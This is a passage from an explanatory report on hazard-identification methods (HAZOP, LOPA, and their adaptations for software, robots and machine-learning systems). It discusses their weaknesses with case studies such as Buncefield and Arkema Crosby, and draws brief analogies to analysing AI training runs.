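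Primatech's *Causes of Process Safety Incidents* (2016) describes a broader count of 68 CSB incidents. The leading issues were abnormal or non-routine work, safeguards, plant siting and procedures, and each incident involved five issues on average. Only about 40 percent of the incidents occurred in processes that OSHA's rule covers. The rule did not require a hazard analysis for the rest, although some companies may have done one anyway.

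*Multi-level Failure, Causality and Hazard Insights via Knowledge Based Systems* (Németh and Cameron, 2018) cites a review of 100 losses of more than $50 million each between 1996 and 2015. The review linked hazard analysis to 7 percent of the losses that began with a mechanical failure and 28 percent of the others. The paper also quotes a combined figure of 48 percent, which cannot be an average of the two because it is higher than both. None of these counts includes the accidents that hazard analyses prevented.

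### Baybutt's critique

The most detailed criticism of the method itself is a 2015 article by Paul Baybutt, a process-safety specialist. Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies* lists the article's main points, several of which fit the evidence above.

The reactor from the previous section illustrates Baybutt's point about compound deviations. Its feed line should deliver 500 kilograms an hour, which releases 83 kilowatts of heat, and its cooling water can remove 120. If dirt in the cooling circuit cuts this to 90 kilowatts, the reactor is still safe at the intended flow. If the flow instead drifts up to 560 kilograms an hour, which releases about 93 kilowatts, the reactor is still safe with clean cooling. If both happen together, the reactor makes more heat than the cooling can remove, yet a team that examined each deviation separately could fairly have called each one harmless.

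Checking every combination is impractical, since a study with 200 deviations has 19,900 pairs. The Grindsted team compromised. They required that no single failure or error could cause a release, and looked at double failures only where a failure seemed especially likely or the combination would lead directly to danger. This is sensible, but it depends on the team's judgment of what is likely. Deviations can also repeat or spread into other parts of the plant, and Baybutt lists both as difficulties. At Grindsted, the HAZOP stopped at the boundary of the new unit and missed the need to protect a tank just beyond it from vacuum. A study of a training run would also need to set its boundary carefully, since many sandboxes may share services outside them.

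The guidewords are limited as well, and so are the parameters they work on. A team has to understand what each parameter means, identify all the relevant aspects of the design intent, and then pick out the deviations that matter. "More" and "less" work well on height, for example, but only if someone thinks to consider height. The forms used at Grindsted had no place for it, so the analysts overlooked that methanol in a raised pipe could run back through a pump and escape.

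Baybutt also objects that HAZOP gives teams little guidance on causes. A printed list of causes is a practical remedy with some evidence behind it. The Grindsted team had studied a similar distillation section in an earlier design and recorded nine possible disturbances, which led to two modifications. For the final design, they used forms with a printed list, and on the corresponding equipment they recorded 19 disturbances and made 12 modifications. The team had more experience by then and the designs were not identical, so the list may not explain all of the increase. But Taylor and colleagues noticed that it helped most toward the end of long sessions, when people were running out of ideas.

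HAZOP also starts in the middle of the accident sequence, with the deviation, which Baybutt considers counterintuitive. Concentrating on one type of hazard, such as fire, can be hard because no guideword corresponds to it. Two of MacGregor's three HAZOPs left out the effects of a fire around the equipment, and AIChE's list of common failings includes undocumented fire scenarios. A separate prompt for fire would be an easy fix.

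Hazards from reactive chemicals are harder for a HAZOP study to find. If the team knows that water reacts with ingredient B, the guideword "as well as" will probably lead them to ask how water could get in, but no guideword can reveal a reaction that nobody knows about. Process Improvement Institute accepts that such gaps have caused spectacular accidents, but attributes them to the way the site gathers its safety information. That is a fair defense of the method, though it does little to help a company handling a new substance. An AI developer may be in that position with every new model, because it can't look up the model's tendencies on a data sheet.

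HAZOP studies can also miss hazards that arise when a process later changes, as the offshore tanks illustrate. Anyone who studied the original design would have found a working level control and about half the later flow.

Baybutt warns that HAZOP's orderly structure can give a false sense of security. MacGregor makes a similar point about worksheets, which often repeat the same causes under several deviations. A client who receives a thick pile of them may assume the study was thorough.

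### How much depends on the team

Many of these weaknesses get worse when people are tired or inexperienced. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards* (2025) found that the completeness of the safeguards in HAZOP records varied significantly with the facilitator's experience. It also found improvement when teams revisited earlier studies, which supports repeating them.

At one facility in MacGregor's data, the HAZOP team listed 96 percent as many causes as the rival method in the first node, but only 20 percent as many in the last. The team may have been tired or short of time. The decline could also simply reflect the equipment, because at the second facility HAZOP did best in the last node. Teams usually limit sessions to half a day to guard against fatigue.

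Attention can fail in a fresh team too. At Grindsted, the team worried that product would freeze and block the pipes, and dealt with this by considering where to heat them. Their attention had moved away from the condenser, where product could also freeze. They had noticed this possibility but thought it minor, and after start-up the condenser blocked more often than they expected. Primatech's *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA* (2018) lists creative thinking, team members' competence and limited resources among the factors that determine how complete a study is.

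Practitioners tend to answer that HAZOP works if a company does it properly. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, says a team will find nearly all the major scenarios if it has an expert leader and members, accurate drawings and procedures, and a good understanding of the process, and if it does separate studies of start-up, shutdown and maintenance. This may be true, and the paired-team results give it some support. But the claim is hard to disprove, because one can nearly always find a condition that a failed study did not meet. The consultancy's own audits also suggest that most real studies do not meet the conditions.

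### Does HAZOP prevent accidents?

None of these studies compares accident rates at similar plants with and without HAZOP. Such a comparison would be difficult because serious accidents are rare and the law already requires hazard analysis at many of the most dangerous plants. Companies that do careful HAZOPs probably also maintain their equipment and train their staff better, so a simple comparison would overstate HAZOP's effect. Major accidents still happen, but this doesn't show whether HAZOP reduces them, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

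The evidence for HAZOP's value is therefore indirect, but reasonably good. Teams find real faults that designers have overlooked, and find them early enough to fix on paper. At Grindsted, the study took about three hours of engineers' time per vessel. The company later used the method at other plants without the researchers, although it could not say how much time or money the first study had saved, or how much harm it had prevented. This evidence justifies doing a HAZOP on a dangerous plant, but not assuming a hazard is absent because the worksheet does not mention it. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment.

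For this reason, Suokas and Pyy recommended that companies keep collecting operating experience after the design study. Pasman and Rogers (2015), in *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks*, likewise want companies to use near misses and upsets to update the list of scenarios. They write that operators usually know little about the HAZOP of their own plant, and that some have no access to it. Operators are the people most likely to see an event that the HAZOP missed, but they may not know that the study left it out.

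## Independent protection layers: how LOPA works and how it has performed

A HAZOP team that finds a way to overfill a tank still has to decide whether the existing safeguards are enough. A LOPA analyst gives each safeguard a probability of failure and multiplies the probabilities together, rather than counting the safeguards as one team did at the ammonia store. Most of the method's rules are about which numbers the analyst may multiply.

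Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, think companies have probably carried out several million of these analyses. Bridges and Dowell helped originate the method and were the main writers of its 2001 textbook. They recall that some of the originators wanted a defense against early standards, which would have required an automatic shutdown system of a set quality with little regard for a plant's existing safeguards. Companies have therefore used LOPA to justify leaving safeguards out as well as adding them.

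### One overfill, worked through

Suppose gasoline is flowing into a storage tank, and operators rely on a gauge to check how full it is. The initiating event is the gauge sticking, and the consequence is the tank overflowing.

The analyst first estimates how often the gauge sticks, say 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. This is the initiating frequency, *f*₀. Next comes a list of the safeguards that qualify as independent protection layers, each with its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed:

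- An operator responds to a high-level alarm that has its own sensor (PFD 0.1).
- A float switch stops the pump (PFD 0.1).
- A separate automatic system closes the inlet valve (PFD 0.01).

The accident happens only if the gauge sticks and all three layers fail:

f = f₀ × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × PFD₃ × …

f = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year

That is one overfill in 100,000 years. The analyst compares this with the frequency the company will tolerate. If the limit is one in a million years, overfills are ten times too frequent, so the company needs another layer with a PFD of 0.1 or a better version of an existing one. The analyst then repeats the calculation with the change.

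Not every overfill kills someone, so some analysts also multiply by the chance that the gasoline ignites, that people are nearby, or that calm weather lets a vapor cloud build up. LOPA practitioners call these factors conditional modifiers.

A tank can also overflow for several reasons, and Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through an example with five. A ship fills the tank 50 times a year, taking 24 hours each time, so a gauge that fails 0.1 times a year can cause an overfill only during the 13.7 percent of the year when the tank is filling. An operator who opens the wrong valves once in 200 attempts makes an average of 0.25 errors a year over 50 fills, however long each fill takes. Chambers multiplies the frequency of each cause by 0.8 for delayed ignition and 0.03 for calm weather.

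| Initiating event | Times a year | Chance that the credited layers all fail | Explosions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks or reads low | 0.1 (0.0137 while filling) | 0.01 | 0.0000033 |
| Operator fills the wrong tank | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.0000060 |
| Operator miscalculates the free space | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.0000060 |
| Ship delivers too much | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.0000060 |
| Inlet valve fails open | 0.02 (0.0027 while filling) | 0.01 | 0.0000007 |
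| All five | | | 0.000022 |

The target in this example is one explosion in ten million years. An analyst who looked only at the worst single cause would ask for an extra layer with a PFD of 0.017, but the five causes together require a PFD of 0.0046. With the 0.017 layer, the total explosion frequency would be almost four times the target. Chambers, who reviewed LOPA studies for the British safety regulator for about 20 years, has often seen companies consider only one cause from one line of a HAZOP.

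### What a safeguard must do to count

The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), a British guide by regulators and industry specialists, requires a protection layer to be effective, independent and auditable.

*Effective* means that the layer can prevent the accident without help from another layer. It has to detect the problem, determine what to do, and act in time. A high-level alarm by itself is not effective because it only alerts the operator. The complete layer includes the sensor, the alarm, the operator, any radio or telephone the operator needs, and the valve or pump that stops the flow of gasoline.

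An automatic shutdown function has the same structure. A sensor measures the level, a logic unit decides whether it is too high, and a final element, usually a valve, closes. If any one of them fails, the tank overflows, so their failure rates add up. In the tank above, suppose the sensor suffers 0.007 dangerous failures a year, the logic unit 0.003 and the valve 0.010, for a total of 0.020. Suppose also that nobody notices a failure until the next test. A part that breaks at a random moment between two tests stays broken for half the interval on average, which gives the approximation that Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, uses:

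PFD ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

With a test every year, the PFD is 0.020 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, as in the example. Even a perfect sensor would lower it only to 0.0065, because the logic unit and valve would still fail. If the site tests the original equipment only every five years, the PFD rises to 0.05, and the tank overflows once in 20,000 years instead of once in 100,000.

A protection layer is *independent* if neither the initiating event nor the failure of another layer can disable it. A safeguard can therefore count as a protection layer in one scenario but not in another. As the table above shows, Chambers gives the gauge's own high-level alarm a PFD of 0.1 when an operator fills the wrong tank, but no credit when the gauge sticks. The reactor's high-flow alarm was likewise useless when the meter it shared read low.

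*Auditable* means that the site can check that the layer still performs as well as the calculation assumes. The Leadership Group wants the site to know how the layer's performance could degrade, what to check and how often, and how it will confirm that people carry out the checks. The site can check a valve by testing it and an operator through training records, drills and observed exercises.

### How long an operator needs

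An alarm counts as a layer only if the operator has enough time to respond to it. Suppose a tank has room for 300 cubic meters between the alarm level and the top. The operator has 33 minutes if gasoline arrives at 550 cubic meters an hour, but only 20 if it arrives at 900. In that time the operator must notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, perhaps telephone the people who control the pipeline, and wait for a valve that may take several minutes to close. If these steps could take 25 minutes, the alarm counts as a layer only at the lower flow rate.

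Besides enough time, the conference paper *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (2017) requires a clear alarm, a practical action, and an operator who is safe once the action is complete. In a worksheet published by Process Improvement Institute (2026), the analysts refuse credit for one low-level alarm because it was part of the cause. They consider another a possible layer because the operator has more than 60 minutes to switch tanks, but only if the operator responds quickly enough.

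The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator that Chambers worked for, sets requirements for alarms according to how much risk reduction a company claims for them. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* requires more documentation, training, maintenance and testing for an alarm that reduces risk by up to a factor of ten than for an ordinary alarm. If a company claims a larger reduction, the whole arrangement, including the operator, has to meet the standard for safety shutdown systems.

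### Rare demands and frequent ones

PFD is a good measure for safeguards that spend most of their lives waiting. IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, uses it for those that face a demand no more than once a year. It rates safeguards that face more frequent demands, or that work continuously, by dangerous failures per hour. Both scales lead to a safety integrity level (SIL):

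| Level | Rare demands: PFD | Frequent demands: dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

The tank's shutoff, with 0.02 dangerous failures a year and a PFD of 0.01, shows why one scale is not enough. If it faces one demand in ten years, the expected number of accidents is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year. If it faces 100 demands a year, the same multiplication gives one accident a year. That is impossible if each accident requires a new failure, because the shutoff fails only once in 50 years on average. When it does fail, the next demand comes within days, long before the annual test, and causes an accident, after which somebody repairs the shutoff. The accident frequency is therefore about the same as the failure rate, 0.02 a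 year, and more frequent testing would barely reduce it.

This reasoning assumes that a safeguard works every time until it breaks. But a person who overlooks one alarm in 100 may well catch the next one. For errors like these, 100 demands a year produce about one miss a year. An analyst has to know which kind of failure is more likely before using either scale, and the same would apply to a monitor that checks AI agents all day.

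### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying PFDs is correct only if the failures are unrelated. A common-cause failure breaks this condition, because one event disables several safeguards at once. Lightning might destroy two sensors, or a technician might calibrate both with the same faulty instrument.

Engineers often allow for this with the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its twin. Suppose either of two identical sensors can trigger a shutdown, and each has a PFD of 0.01. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on one demand in 10,000. If β is 0.1, then roughly:

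PFD of the pair ≈ β × PFD + ((1 − β) × PFD)²

= 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

The pair is about 11 times as likely to fail as multiplying the two sensors' failure probabilities would suggest. Adding a third identical sensor would lower the probability of failure only to about 0.001, because the common causes would disable it too. A sensor that works on a different principle would probably help more.

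LOPA's formula has no β factor for failures shared between layers. It treats the layers as independent, which the independence test is supposed to ensure. In the gasoline tank example, the analyst calculated that all three layers would fail on one demand in 10,000. If an overlooked event disabled all three on one demand in 1,000, the tank would overflow about 11 times as often as calculated.

Bridges and colleagues describe how companies leave common causes of failure out of their calculations. A shutdown function may have two sensors and two valves connected by one logic unit. One of the originators has seen organizations treat this as two functions, each with one sensor and one valve, and multiply their PFDs. With the figures used above, each half has a PFD of 0.01, so the product is 0.0001. But the shared logic unit alone has a PFD of 0.0015, so the true figure is at least 15 times higher,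 before counting anything that could disable both sensors or both valves.

### Buncefield: two safeguards, neither working

On the evening of December 10, 2005, a pipeline began delivering gasoline to Tank 912, a six-million-liter tank at the Buncefield depot north of London. The tank had a gauge with three high-level alarms. It also had an independent switch, set above the alarm levels, that was supposed to close the incoming valves and sound its own alarm. *Buncefield*, an account by Britain's regulators for major accident hazards, the COMAH Competent Authority, explains what happened to the gauge, its alarms and the switch.

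At 3:05 the next morning, the gauge stuck. All three alarms depended on it, so none sounded, and the supervisors were used to relying on alarms to know when to act. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic meters an hour without their knowledge. The independent switch did not respond either. Gasoline began to spill from the roof at 5:37, and a vapor cloud spread to about 360 meters across. It exploded just after 6:01, when someone pressed the fire alarm and a firewater pump started, probably igniting the vapor. By then more than 250,000 liters had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because it was early on a Sunday. The fire lasted five days.

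The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on August 31, a rate of about 50 times a year, so the accident did not require an unlucky coincidence of rare failures. In British LOPA studies submitted after the accident, a common assumption for such systems was about 0.1 dangerous failures a year. The gauge stuck at hundreds of times that rate, although the comparison is a little unfair because supervisors caught the earlier failures and a stuck gauge matters only when a tank is nearly full.

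The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The manufacturer had not made this clear, and the contractor who installed the switch did not fit the padlock, apparently thinking it was there to prevent tampering. Without it, the lever could be left in or fall into the inoperable position after a test. Testing normally lowers a safeguard's PFD, but testing this switch could disable it until somebody noticed.

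The gauge and the switch shared no essential parts and would look independent on a diagram, but the same contractor maintained the gauge and supplied the switch, and the same managers lacked a reliable record of faults in either. In 2004, Tank 912 had operated for about three months with a switch that staff knew was broken. A neighboring tank had gone without a working switch for at least nine months. The control screen also showed an emergency stop button that nobody had connected, and some supervisors didn't know this.

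### Fifteen studies of fuel tanks

After the explosion, a joint group of regulators and companies recommended using LOPA to decide how good the overfill protection at British fuel depots needed to be. HSE collected 15 of the resulting LOPA studies and passed them to its research arm, the Health and Safety Laboratory. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examines seven of them in detail and tabulates the numbers from all 15.

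| Quantity | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All initiating events, per year | 0.000235 | 11.8 | 50,000 |
| Chance that every credited layer fails | 0.001 | 0.19 | 190 |
| Final accident frequency, per year | 0.00000002 | 0.002 | 100,000 |

The last row leaves out one study whose tabulated frequency was higher with safeguards than without them. The remaining spread is partly due to real differences in the sites' fuels, equipment and delivery routes, and partly due to differences in how the companies counted initiating events. The company with the highest initiating frequency counted every operator error, including 9.22 miscalculations of free space a year, and relied on later layers to catch them. The company with the lowest had already factored several checks into the frequencies of its initiating events. The two companies' frequencies differed by a factor of 50,000 at the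 start of the calculation but only about 500 at the end.

The low figure was still hard to believe. For one initiating event, a ship arriving with too much ethanol, that company multiplied 14 deliveries a year by a 0.001 chance of wrong documents, a 0.001 chance that an inspector misses the excess, and a 0.1 chance that the tank operator also misses it, to get one event in about 700,000 years. Chambers and colleagues doubted that the steps were independent, and found that several other studies also divided events into small pieces.

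The most common problem was that all 15 studies used figures from tables in IEC 61511, the process-industry version of IEC 61508, without enough justification. None of the studies explained how the company had identified its initiating events, so a reviewer could not tell what was missing. Many failed to show that their layers were independent, and often two layers seemed to share a level sensor or a controller. Several companies counted low staffing twice, first to argue that few people would be near an explosion and then to argue that few of those people would die.

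One study took credit for two gas and liquid detectors that the company might install in the future, which lowered the estimated chance of missing an overflow from 0.75 to 0.019. Another reduced its risk estimate tenfold for staff training, the site fire alarm and emergency procedures, none of which the reviewers would accept. Only one of the 15 studies tested how much its result depended on an uncertain input.

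Chambers and colleagues took the documents at face value, without other knowledge of the sites, and warned that some of their comments may be wrong. Eleven of the 15 studies recommended a new or upgraded shutdown system built to a recognized reliability level, which the reviewers thought was a good position given the problems with the numbers. A LOPA can apparently lead to a sensible decision despite poor figures, at least when the choice is whether to add a shutoff valve. Such figures are less reassuring when a company uses them to conclude that it need do nothing, as happened in three of the studies.

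The Leadership Group published guidance in December 2009 in response to these findings, and regulators then asked for new studies covering the 50 British sites with relevant tanks. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) reports that the evidence companies supplied had improved, but many of the errors remained. One study assumed that a second operator would check the first one's reading, gave each a 0.001 chance of error, and multiplied these to get one in a million. The two errors may not be independent, because people who work together tend to share assumptions, and a check may add little if the second person expects the first to be right. Another group of studies estimated the chance of ignition from data on blowouts at offshore platforms. An engineer at one company could not say where its error rates came from, only that the company had always used them.

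Chambers and Pearson do not say how often each error occurred, so it is impossible to tell how much the guidance helped.

### Arkema Crosby: four credits and one flood

Arkema's plant in Crosby, Texas, stored organic peroxides, chemicals that decompose and catch fire if they get too warm. Some needed continuous refrigeration. In 2013, a team at the plant considered what would happen if the power failed. It rated the risk as intolerable without safeguards, then assigned four levels of risk reduction: two for emergency generators, one for a liquid nitrogen cooling system, and one for moving the chemicals to another refrigerated building or to refrigerated trailers. With these reductions, the team rated the risk as tolerable and recommended nothing further.

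CSB's *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018) describes how flooding from Hurricane Harvey disabled each safeguard in turn at a Texas plant in August 2017. Water reached the main transformers at about 2:00 a.m. on August 28. The generators started, but the rising water forced workers to turn them off. It also flooded the nitrogen pipes. Workers had been moving the peroxides into nine trailers, but the forklifts and trucks began to fail, and three trailers remained on low ground where water was entering their fuel tanks. Those three burned, and emergency crews later set fire to the other six to end the danger and let residents return. Over 350,000 pounds of peroxides burned, 21 people sought medical attention, and more than 200 residents were away from home for a week.

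A rough calculation shows how much a single common cause can matter. Suppose the plant loses power once in two years and each credit represents the usual factor of ten. The four credits then reduce the frequency of a dangerous loss of cooling to 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 a year. If a flood that disables everything comes once in 2,000 years, it adds 0.0005 a year, ten times the original figure. A fifth safeguard at ground level would lower the calculated frequency without reducing the flood risk.

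Arkema's LOPA manual listed floods as possible initiating events and did not allow credit for a safeguard that the initiating event could disable. But the 2013 analysis did not document any flood scenario, so nobody applied the rule to one. Employees with decades of experience remembered no more than two feet of water, while Harvey brought over five feet to parts of the site. A 2016 report from the company's insurer had identified the flood risk, but apparently no one then at the plant knew about it.

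CSB repeated the assessment for a flood as severe as Harvey and gave the safeguards no credit. On a risk matrix resembling Arkema's, the result was "evaluate options," one step below intolerable, because such a flood is so rare. The agency also thought the existing safeguards could probably have handled a flood expected once in 100 years. Even with a better analysis, the company might therefore have accepted some of the risk, but it would at least have had to make that choice. CSB's *Arkema Inc. Chemical Plant Fire* recommends industry guidance on extreme weather, including how to address safeguards that one event could disable together.

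### What the method's originators now criticize

The problems in Britain were not unusual. *The "original" LOPA*, an entry in the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, draws on HSE's comparison to describe the original method as "non-unambiguous." Bridges and colleagues put more of the blame on users, who choose a PFD from a list without checking that their equipment achieves it or maintaining the equipment so that it does.

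The clearest example is the relief valve, which opens to let pressure out of a vessel. Several companies found that the relief valve had a PFD of 0.001 to 0.02. Many sites, however, have a second valve in the same pipe so that workers can isolate the relief valve for maintenance. The chance that somebody had left the second valve closed was 0.01 to 0.04, even where it carried a tag saying it was sealed open. An analyst who used only the relief valve's PFD could overstate the protection many times over.

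Shutdown systems have a similar problem. The SIL calculation in the standards covers a system's instruments but leaves out the chance that someone switches the system off for maintenance and forgets to switch it back on, or miscalibrates several sensors in the same way. Bridges and colleagues argue that including these errors can lower a system's rating from SIL 3 to SIL 1.

Errors can also make a plant look more dangerous than it is. Some teams assume a vessel will burst as soon as the pressure exceeds the relief valve's setting. Manufacturers test vessels at 130 or 150 percent of that pressure, and Bridges and colleagues would not expect a catastrophic rupture below 300 or 400 percent. A company that makes this mistake may spend money on the wrong scenario.

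The American Institute of Chemical Engineers responded with two more books, one on conditional modifiers and related factors and the other, *Guidelines for Initiating Events and Independent Protection Layers* (2015), on how to justify, maintain and validate the numbers. Under the *Guidelines*, companies should assume a PFD of 0.1 for a relief valve with isolation valves around it until they have audited their error rate or installed something more reliable, such as an interlock that prevents start-up while the path is closed. Bridges, who was the book's main author until 2012, praises much of it but says it lacks essential text on how to measure a human response to an alarm. Most companies that Bridges and colleagues deal with still have no program for testing this. The consultancy they work for advises companies on these matters, but the British reviews independently found the same weaknesses.

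Accidents are too rare to check a LOPA's final estimate against. If 100 tanks each overflow once in 100,000 years, the first overflow would come after about 1,000 years on average. The inputs are easier to check, because gauges stick, alarms sound and valves fail their tests far more often than tanks overflow. Bridges and colleagues want companies to treat every failed layer, and every demand that reaches the last one or two layers, as a near miss. They think companies should report 20 to 100 near misses for each accident with losses, but estimate that the industry reports about two. Companies therefore fail to record most of the evidence that could correct the PFDs.

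Better data would not make LOPA suitable for scenarios in which the protection layers depend on one another. Bridges and colleagues say that LOPA cannot be used in these cases and that the analyst needs a fault tree or an event tree, which follows the possible sequences after an initiating event. Chambers said in a 2016 presentation that LOPA is "not well suited to complex systems" because significant dependence between failures violates its assumptions. At fuel depots, the recurring problem was that the operator who ran the normal process was also supposed to notice when it went wrong.

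## Guidewords for software and machine learning

Before a LOPA of a training run, a team would need scenarios involving tasks, tool calls and rewards. HAZOP's guidewords help teams find scenarios, but ICI developed them for chemicals moving through pipes. Engineers have since adapted them for control computers, robots and systems that contain learned models.

### From pipes to messages

*Computer Control and Human Error*, a book about incidents at computer-controlled plants, describes mistakes in data entry, operators who weren't told about a program change, and people who treated the computer as a "black box." An ordinary HAZOP of the pipes could easily miss all three.

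ICI responded with the computer hazard and operability study, or CHAZOP. According to Pumfrey's *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (1999), ICI's version was really a checklist drawn from the company's database of past accidents and incidents. From 1988, ICI applied it to all new computerized controls on its sites. The questions covered general matters such as the power supply, so Pumfrey did not think they could support a detailed analysis of other computer systems. Other engineers use the same name for a full examination of a computer system, as in *Advanced Aspects of HAZOP Study* in *HAZOP: Guide to Best Practice*.

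In the early 1990s, several groups tried using guidewords on computers. Burns and Pitblado proposed an ordinary HAZOP of the plant, a second study of the control computer's signals and actions, and a third of the information people receive and what they do with it. They used "no," "more," "less" and "wrong" for the computer study. Pumfrey found it unclear whether they meant to cover the signals inside the computer or only those going in and out.

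The UK Ministry of Defence advanced this work when it drafted a safety standard that allowed it to require HAZOP on defense projects. No suitable guidance existed for applying HAZOP to programmable electronic systems, so the ministry hired Cambridge Consultants to write it. The resulting guide, Defence Standard 00-58, *Hazop Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics* (1996), could be applied to any system at various stages of its life. It uses "attributes" for what chemical engineers call parameters.

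Pumfrey developed a related method, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), at about the same time. SHARD treats each transmission of information as a *service* that should deliver a particular value at a particular time. The team therefore asks whether the message arrives, when it arrives and what it contains, instead of asking about flow, pressure and temperature as a chemical engineer would.

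Suppose the control computer in the earlier reactor example should send the feed valve one message at 9:00, after the stirrer has started, telling it to open 40 percent. SHARD's five guidewords give:

| Guideword | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | The message never arrives |
| Commission | The valve receives an extra message during cleaning |
| Early | The message arrives before the stirrer starts |
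| Late | The message arrives at 11:00 |
| Value | The message tells the valve to open 80 percent |

A deviation can change form as it moves through a computer. If the flow meter stops sending readings, the controller may keep using the last one in its memory. The omission has then become a wrong value, and the display still shows a normal flow.

Analysts using SHARD start with the system's outputs and work backward. A control computer can hurt people only through what it sends out, so if no deviation in an output is dangerous, the team can spend little time on the internal messages that contribute only to that output. Before applying guidewords to a message, they check that its intended behavior is safe, because the specification may be wrong. This check partly addresses HAZOP's assumption that accidents begin as deviations, but it works only if someone recognizes that the specified behavior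 is unsafe.

### What the SHARD trials found

Pumfrey's first version had a detailed table of guidewords for each type of data and each way of sending it. In a trial on an aircraft subsystem, the team spent much of its time arguing about and revising the table. Its members would have preferred a few general words, and Pumfrey concluded that guidewords matter most as "discussion starters."

That team got through only seven data flows in two days. Some members could not read the design notation, and many questions came up that nobody present could answer. The team still confirmed a suspected hazard that an earlier analysis of the same system had not described.

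A larger study of a computer-assisted car brake covered 73 deviations in nine data flows and took two researchers about 300 hours, or roughly four hours per deviation. Much of that time went to repeated work, because the researchers kept improving the design as they found faults, which invalidated their earlier analysis. At one point their worksheets matched no version of the design. Pumfrey concluded that each analysis must refer to one frozen version. The study also showed that the team could not analyze the application software alone, because faults in the hardware and operating system could cause some of the critical deviations.

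In an industrial trial at British Aerospace Airbus, SHARD revealed a problem that the project's developers had discovered only during rig testing. The analysis cost less than 4% as much as the redevelopment that followed, though Pumfrey warns that this one discovery distorts the comparison. None of the trials measured what share of a system's hazards SHARD finds. By 1999 no company had used it on a live project, although at least two had provisionally recommended it.

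### Robots that work beside people

A robot that helps a patient stand up can cause a fall if the patient does something the designers did not expect, even when every message is intact. HAZOP-UML therefore includes people in the analysis. It applies guidewords to diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for describing software and systems. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes its use on three robots.

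The method builds its nodes from three kinds of diagram:

- A *use case* describes a task, such as helping the patient stand. The analyst applies six guidewords to the conditions that should hold before, during and after it.
- A *sequence diagram* shows the messages between person and robot, including physical ones such as a push on the handles. The analyst questions their order, timing, sender and receiver, contents, and any condition for sending them.
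- A *state machine* shows the robot's modes and what makes it switch between them.

Most of the guidewords are the standard ones with new interpretations. For example, one condition for a robot to help a patient stand up is that its battery has enough charge. Applying "No" to this condition gives the case where the robot starts lifting with too little charge, stops halfway and lets the patient fall. The analyst recommended calculating the worst-case power consumption in advance and using the lowest plausible estimate of the remaining charge.

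The table combines the results for use cases and sequence diagrams:

| | Factory robot with an arm | Robotic walking aid | Factory parts carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions and messages | 130 | 97 | 176 |
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations the analyst could interpret | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Interpreted deviations with a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

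A different analyst worked on each project, and each needed less than half a month. Guiochet considered the three projects similar in complexity, yet the share of deviations the analyst could interpret ranged from 6 to 45 percent. Some of this variation probably reflects the analysts' judgment about what was worth recording. The parts carrier had the lowest share and the most hazards, which fits MacGregor's warning about thick worksheets.

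For the walking aid, Guiochet compared the results with those of a preliminary hazard analysis, in which a safety analyst and robot experts had listed hazards in a workshop. The workshop found six hazards. HAZOP-UML found the same six and ten more, including the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. Analyzing the state machine meant considering another 215 deviations, which revealed no new hazards but led to some different recommendations. These results are encouraging, but they come from one comparison, by the method's developer, with a less detailed method.

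Guiochet also admits several gaps in the method. It covers the robot's tasks but not ordinary machine hazards such as electrocution. The diagrams omit surrounding conditions such as poor light, which could change both the deviations and their consequences. Turning a worksheet into a sensible list of hazards still takes an expert, because the same event can be a cause in one row and a consequence in another.

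Guiochet thinks one analyst can do most of the work because the diagrams already contain the experts' knowledge. But Pumfrey reports that one researcher working alone on the car brake made significantly slower progress per hour than a pair, mainly because the researcher ran out of ideas or got lost in detail.

### A learned component in an underwater vehicle

The robot studies treated software as human-written. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) extend HAZOP to systems with a learned component in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They illustrate their method, HILLS, with an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an image-recognition model to find its dock.

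HILLS divides the analysis into three levels, with 11 nodes in this case:

| Level | Nodes |
|---|---|
| System | User; hardware; data transmission |
| Machine-learning lifecycle | Data collection; labeling; preprocessing; hyperparameter setting; deployment; localization |
| Inside the model | Feature extraction; object detection |

Hyperparameters are the settings that developers choose for a model and its training. HILLS makes each layer of a very small neural network a node, but groups the layers of a larger one into blocks by function.

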